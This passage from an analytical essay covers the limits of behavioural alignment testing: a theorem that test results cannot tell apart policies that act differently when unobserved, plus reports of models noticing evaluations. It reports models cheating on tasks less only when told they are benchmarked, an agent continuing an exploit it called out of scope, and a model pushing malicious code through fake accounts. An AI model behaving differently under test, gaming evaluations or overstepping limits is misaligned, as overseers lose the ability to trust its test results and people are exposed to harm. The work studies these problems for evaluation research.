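Even narrow goals involve contested judgements. Großmann gives the example of an attempt to remove bias from the way a program represents words. The researchers removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so they had to decide which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning.

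Targets also change, and AI may help to change them. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for cases where a system's actions influence the preferences and values that people later use to judge it. Suppose a skin classifier gives weight to a colour pattern, and dermatologists who work with it start to treat that pattern as relevant. If they then draw new reference regions, the classifier's alignment score will rise even though the classifier hasn't changed.

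The hospital could detect this by scoring the classifier against both the old and the new regions, or by having dermatologists who have never used the classifier draw regions for comparison. These comparisons would show that the reference had changed, but not whether it had improved, because the dermatologists who drew the new regions may have learned either a misleading cue or a real sign of cancer from the classifier.

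### Two replies

Gabriel replies that people can agree on a fair way to choose principles even when they disagree about values. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, which does not require discovering the true moral theory. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. For example, a committee can decide by a fair vote that ink must not matter, but the network may still use it.

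Moving the problem may still be progress. People often accept the result of an election or court case that they disagree with, and outsiders can check who took part in a process and whether it followed its own rules. The process also produces a dated document, which gives a metric the reference it needs. But someone must still apply general principles to particular cases, and, as with the moral-reasoning rubrics, the wording of a criterion can change a score considerably.

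The other reply is to choose narrow targets. Großmann accepts that developers can achieve well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and gives the example of limiting an agent to approved actions. One case he describes supports this reply, because we can call the agent's behavior misaligned without a theory of human values. When AI agents took part in the recent OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking, one of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

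Großmann answers that even a clear target doesn't allow a general guarantee, and that rare failures add up when millions of people use a system. If an agent never breaks the rule in 3,000 randomly chosen tasks, a tester can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than about 0.1% of all tasks. Over a million tasks, that still allows up to about 1,000 violations. A measured rate with a known margin of error is enough for many purposes, but not when a single violation would be a disaster.

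The calculation assumes that the agent behaves during the test as it would in use.

### Two policies that pass the same test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose one skin classifier always judges by the lesion. A second does so when the picture has the sharpness of the camera used in clinical studies, but judges by ink when the picture comes from a phone. If researchers photograph 130 lesions with and without ink, using the study camera, both classifiers give identical answers and pass. Another 10,000 pictures from the same camera would not distinguish them, but a few pictures from a phone might.

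Three definitions make the example general.

- An *evaluation regime* is a finite testing procedure. It determines which interactions the tester can observe.
- *Evaluation awareness* means that a model's behaviour depends on some signal that carries information about whether it is in a test. The sharpness of a picture would do, so the term doesn't imply that the model understands anything or intends to deceive.
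- An *indistinguishability set* contains every policy, or complete rule for behaviour, that would produce the same test results with the same probabilities.

If $\theta$ stands for a policy and $P_\theta(D)$ for the probability that testing it under regime $E$ yields the record $D$, the set is

$$\mathcal{I}(E, \theta) = \{\theta' : P_{\theta'}(D) = P_\theta(D) \text{ for every possible record } D\}$$

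The two classifiers are in the same set. Santos-Grueiro's theorem says that a behavioural test can't identify which of the policies in such a set a model follows. It has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible policies include ones that react to a signal of being in a test.
- At least two possible policies agree in every tested situation and differ elsewhere.

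The probability of a test record depends only on how the tester runs the test and how the model responds in the tested situations. Two policies that respond identically in those situations produce the same records with the same probabilities, so no analysis of the records can identify which policy produced them better than guessing would.

The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the interesting question is whether real models nearly satisfy it. The theorem shows why evaluation awareness is worse than an ordinary gap in testing. A tester can shrink an ordinary gap by drawing test cases at random from real use, but if the model can tell they are tests, its answers no longer represent real use.

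Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation of a program that has to cross a grid without falling into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails line a bridge. One policy avoids lava everywhere. The other also tries to minimise its steps, so it takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Outside the test, guardrails are present only half the time.

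| Policy | Failures in the test | Failures outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava when there are guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

With 100,000 runs for each figure, the test results amount to 9 failures against 8. The second policy even looks slightly better.

He also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to output one label when told in its instructions that it was under evaluation and another when told it was in deployment. With the wording used in training, it gave the right label every time, even on new prompts. When he reworded the instructions, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label.

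Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence against the hope that training excludes such policies by favouring simple rules. But he trained the model to switch, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn such a policy, not that it would do so when nobody intends it. The switch also depended on particular words, so a tester who varied the wording would have noticed the problem.

He considers testing indispensable for finding failures, but objects to treating a passed test as proof of how a model behaves everywhere. He also says that compliant behaviour is not a sign of deception, and that the theorem does not apply to systems too simple to react to their context.

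He also derives a limit on how different behaviour in tests and in use can be. Let $V$ be the largest possible difference between how often a model does something in tests and how often it does it in use, and let $I(Z;R)$ be the information that the signals available to the model carry about which of the two it is in. If tests and real use are equally likely,

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Suppose a model's only signal of whether it is being tested is a cue that is right 60% of the time. The cue carries about 0.02 nats of information, so the rates of a behaviour in tests and in use can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. More realistic tests therefore help, but the limit is loose for rare behaviour. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of tests, the formula still allows a rate of up to 21% in use, even with the 60% cue.

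### Do current models notice tests?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model could consider this possibility without believing it, and a cautious model might also raise the question in ordinary work. The figure would be more informative alongside the equivalent rate in real use.

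OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether its models respect warnings, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures. The researchers compared six models' results on a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

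All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because a warning then looks like a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly and tested only six models. Still, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

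A test can make a model look better or worse than it is. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted the suspicions that Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, expressed in its reasoning during a safety test. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. When they wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves, 10 of 11 openings moved compliance in the expected direction. Reporting a single rate of evaluation awareness hides this difference.

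Anthropic has looked for test awareness in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that internal signs of this awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that the model's suspicions that it is being tested make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

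Some evaluators have already run into the problem that Santos-Grueiro describes. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code approved by a real developer. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or evaluation awareness. Both explanations fit the test results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned that it might be being tested that the tests were unreliable.

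Developers can make tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates real deployment settings, and OpenAI has models continue real, anonymised conversations. But OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can still reveal the simulation, and that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

### What evidence about reasons adds

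Evidence about a model's reasons can support predictions about untested cases, which a list of its correct answers cannot do. For example, if a classifier calls a mole dangerous because of its border, it should also call the mole dangerous in a phone picture, because the border is still there.

Signs that a model is being tested are like ink beside a mole. They can predict which behaviour people will reward, but nobody intends them to be the reason for good behaviour. The same counterfactual check applies, which is to change the cue and see whether the behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

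| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions, but its honesty depended much more on the cue. It therefore looks better if the target is behaviour and worse if the target is honesty for the right reasons. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from one task. The method also cannot show how a model behaves outside tests, because the runs without the added line were tests too, and the model may have suspected this. OpenAI's comparison with real use avoids this problem, but it requires records of real use, and some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

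A model's written reasoning can reveal that it has noticed a test, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it hasn't. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the awareness that models express as a lower bound on their actual awareness. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge of evaluation procedures can make models behave more safely in tests even when they never mention being tested.

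A model's stated reasons may also be bad. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that the situation isn't real.

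Santos-Grueiro notes that internal activations can distinguish two policies with identical test behaviour if the activations differ in some tested situations. The second skin classifier has to detect the study camera before it uses the lesion, so that detection might show up in its activations even on pictures where it answers correctly.

Researchers can also change a model's internal states. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely in some cases to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. This is strong evidence that test awareness had been preventing some bad behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a useful check on the method. Researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data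 a piece of code handles) only during tests, so they knew what a successful intervention should do. When they pushed the model's activations towards the state for real use, it added fewer type hints.

Suppressing awareness may work less cleanly when it was not deliberately introduced. Zhuang and Aranguri warn that the overall rate can fall while the suspicions that matter for safety stay the same. As with swapping internal states, suppression may also put the model in a state it never reaches in real use.

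Activations recorded during a test are also a finite set of observations, so the theorem can apply to them too. Suppose a third skin classifier contains a component that reacts to a flaw found only in phone pictures and is inactive on all others. On the study camera's pictures, its outputs and activations would match those of the same classifier without that component. Saliency maps, concept tests and swapped internal states would correctly show that it used the lesion in every test picture. Finding the component would require examining the network's weights or testing the classifier on phone pictures.
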